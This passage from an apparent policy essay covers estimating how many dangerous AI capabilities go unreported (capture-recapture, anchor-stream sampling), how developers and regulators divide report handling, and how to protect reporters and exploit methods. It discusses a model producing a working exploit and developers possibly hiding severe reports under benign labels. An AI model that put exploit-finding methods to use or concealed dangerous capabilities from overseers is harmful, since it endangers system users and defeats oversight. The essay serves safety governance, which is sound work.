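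N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ is 40, n₂ is 30 and m is 12, so the estimate is about 97, with a 95% interval of very roughly 65 to 129.

The method requires that a case found by one channel is no more likely than any other to be found by the second, which isn't true when some cases are widely publicized. Suppose there are 100 cases, and 20 of them become famous, so both channels find all 20. Of the other 80, the forum search finds 20 and the form finds 10, with two or three in common by chance. The channels still find 40 and 30 cases, but now they share 22 or 23. The formula then gives a total of about 53, so the developer would wrongly believe that it had found nearly every case.

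*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in medicine, where the doctors who enter a diagnosis in hospital records often notify the other registers too. It strongly recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can check whether any two depend on each other. Bug hunters could cause the opposite error if those who use the form must promise not to post, because the overlap will then be too small and the estimate too high.

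Three other assumptions may fail. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists them as a fixed population, reliable matching of cases between sources, and an equal chance for every case to enter each source. A new model version changes the population. Poor deduplication hides matches, which inflates the estimated total. Criminals who avoid both channels have no chance of appearing in either, so the estimate leaves them out.

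A random sample solves the problem of dependence, because publicity can't affect which cases it includes. Doerfler and colleagues call this an "anchor stream", and apply it to cancer recurrences by comparing hospitals' reports with a random sample of 200 patients' records. A developer could do the same with its logs. Suppose users have reported 58 sessions that produced a dangerous exploit, and the developer searches a random 10% of all sessions and finds four more. The estimated total is

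58 + 4 / 0.10 = 98

The estimate has a margin of error of about 37 either way, and it is valid only if the search recognises every exploit in the sessions it covers. But the estimate includes users who would never have reported anything, except those who run the model elsewhere.

A developer may also want to know how often users will run into an ability nobody has reported yet. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates this for software bugs as s / n, where n is the number of reports and s is the number of bugs that only one person reported. If 60 independent, genuine reports cover 25 abilities, nine of which appear only once, the chance that the next such report describes a new ability is about 9 / 60, or 15%.

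The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was too low in 47% of samples. Copied reports would make underestimates more likely. If 40 people repeat a famous prompt and the developer counts them all, the estimate falls from 15% to 9% although nobody has learned anything new. The procedure therefore counts independent finders separately from reports.

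### What developers and regulators can each do

The developer has the logs and the old versions of the model, and can run the model with its filters off, so it should do most of the reproducing and testing. A regulator on its own probably couldn't have matched the programmer's session to a log entry.

Only a regulator or another central body can see reports about every company. If three developers each receive one vague report about file servers, each might reasonably choose to watch, but a regulator with all three reports would have grounds to ask for tests. According to Longpre and colleagues, there is little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. A small office could sensibly follow the rule in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*, which makes CERT/CC more likely to take on a case that involves several suppliers and less likely if the suppliers are already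 dealing with it.

Many users will first report a problem to someone other than the developer or a regulator. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Someone who uses a model through another company's coding tool will probably complain to that company, so the model's developer should require the company to pass on reports about the model's capabilities.

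Developers also have a conflict of interest, because confirming a dangerous ability may cost them sales or delay their next release. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model may lose customers to less careful competitors. A developer can reduce the conflict by setting its thresholds before a report arrives and letting staff outside the product team apply them. Outsiders may have conflicts too, since a rival could submit exaggerated reports.

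A regulator can check a developer's decisions by requiring a list of the severe reports it closed, then choosing some at random and asking for the evidence. NHTSA's experience suggests that having the power to do this isn't enough. The agency had the authority to inspect carmakers' records of early warnings but had never used it, and its director of defect investigations told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that the agency relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. Some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in their reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor". AI developers could as easily hide a severe report by filing a working exploit under "coding assistance".

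Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid inviting reports that would reflect badly on it, and that people report more freely to a body that can't punish them. The US aviation regulator therefore lets NASA run its confidential reporting system, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar system for railways, also run by NASA. A neutral host would probably help with AI reports, but it can't make developers take part.

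### Protecting the reporter and the method

The programmer's session record may contain an employer's private code, passwords or evidence that the programmer broke the model's terms of use. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let people report anonymously. If the programmer had been fully anonymous, the reviewer could not have asked for the session record. A mailbox that hides the reporter's name but lets the reviewer reply would keep most of the benefit of anonymity. The reporter could remove passwords and private code before sending anything, and the developer could promise not to close the accounts of people who report in good faith.

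The exploit itself needs more protection. The developer should ask the programmer not to post the code, and should share it with as few people as possible beyond the file server's maintainers. CERT/CC warns that the chance of a leak grows dramatically as more parties get involved. A central database of untested or unfixed exploits would also attract attackers, which is one reason the form designed by Longpre and colleagues doesn't store reports by default. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainers should warn users even if there is no fix yet.

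CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* separates the decision to act on a report from the decision to publish it. AI developers have an extra reason to do the same, because the prompts and agent software used to find the flaw might find another in a different program, even after a patch makes this exploit useless on updated servers. After the patch, the developer could publish the success rates and the comparison with the older model, and share the full method only with testers and developers who need it to check their own models.
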